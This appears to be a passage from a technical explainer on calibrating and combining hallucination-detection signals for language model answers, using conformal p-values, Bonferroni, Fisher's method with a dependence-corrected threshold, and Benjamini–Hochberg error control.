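A valid rule can also rank answers worse than the best single signal does. Suppose a detector applies Bonferroni to a signal with a separation of 1.2 and an independent, uninformative signal. False alarms stay within the limit, but the AUROC falls from 0.802 to 0.743 because the uninformative signal sometimes produces the smallest p-value on a correct answer. Validity concerns only correct answers, so it does not guarantee that a combination separates them well from hallucinated ones.

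A combination with a lower AUROC than the best single score can still catch more hallucinations at a particular threshold. On HaluEval with judge labels, Li and colleagues' combination had the lower AUROC, but at a false alarm rate of 10% it caught more hallucinations than any single score for all four models, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

A developer can pursue both goals by combining the signals before calibrating. Bates and colleagues' argument applies to any score fitted on separate data, including a logistic combination with learned weights. The developer computes the combined score for a fresh set of correct answers, then uses those scores to convert each new answer's combined score into one conformal p-value. The signals overlap in the calibration answers just as they do in new answers from the same source, so the developer doesn't need to correct for dependence. With five copies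 of a signal, this would catch 33% of hallucinations at a limit of 5%, compared with 13% for Bonferroni. However, the developer has to keep some correct answers out of the fitting.

### Testing many answers against one calibration set

P-values for different answers are also dependent if they come from the same calibration set. If the calibration answers happen to have unusually low scores, every new answer looks riskier than it should. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration answers, the correlation between the p-values of two new correct answers is 1/(n + 2), or just under 0.01 when n is 100.

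Even such a small correlation matters when a test combines many p-values. Suppose a developer uses Fisher's method to test whether a long report contains any hallucinated claims, and the report has three times as many claims as there are calibration examples. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would wrongly reject 20.5% of fully correct reports. As the number of claims per calibration example grows, the actual false alarm rate approaches 50%.

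A higher critical value fixes this. For m claims and n calibration examples, *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives it as

c√(1 + m/n) − 2m(√(1 + m/n) − 1),

where c is the usual chi-square threshold. For 300 claims and 100 calibration examples, it rises from about 658 to 716. The correction assumes that both numbers are large, and it handles only the dependence from sharing a calibration set. Claims that depend on each other for another reason, such as repeating the same mistake, would still cause double-counting.

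A developer can choose which answers to flag with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of flags that are false at or below α. It compares the jth smallest of m p-values with αj/m. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure remains valid when the p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. A developer who tests 1,000 otherwise independent answers can therefore omit the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which would divide every threshold by about 7.5.

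This limit holds only on average over calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set could still get too many false flags. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values to be valid for most individual calibration sets, which protects each developer better but sometimes reduces the number of detections.
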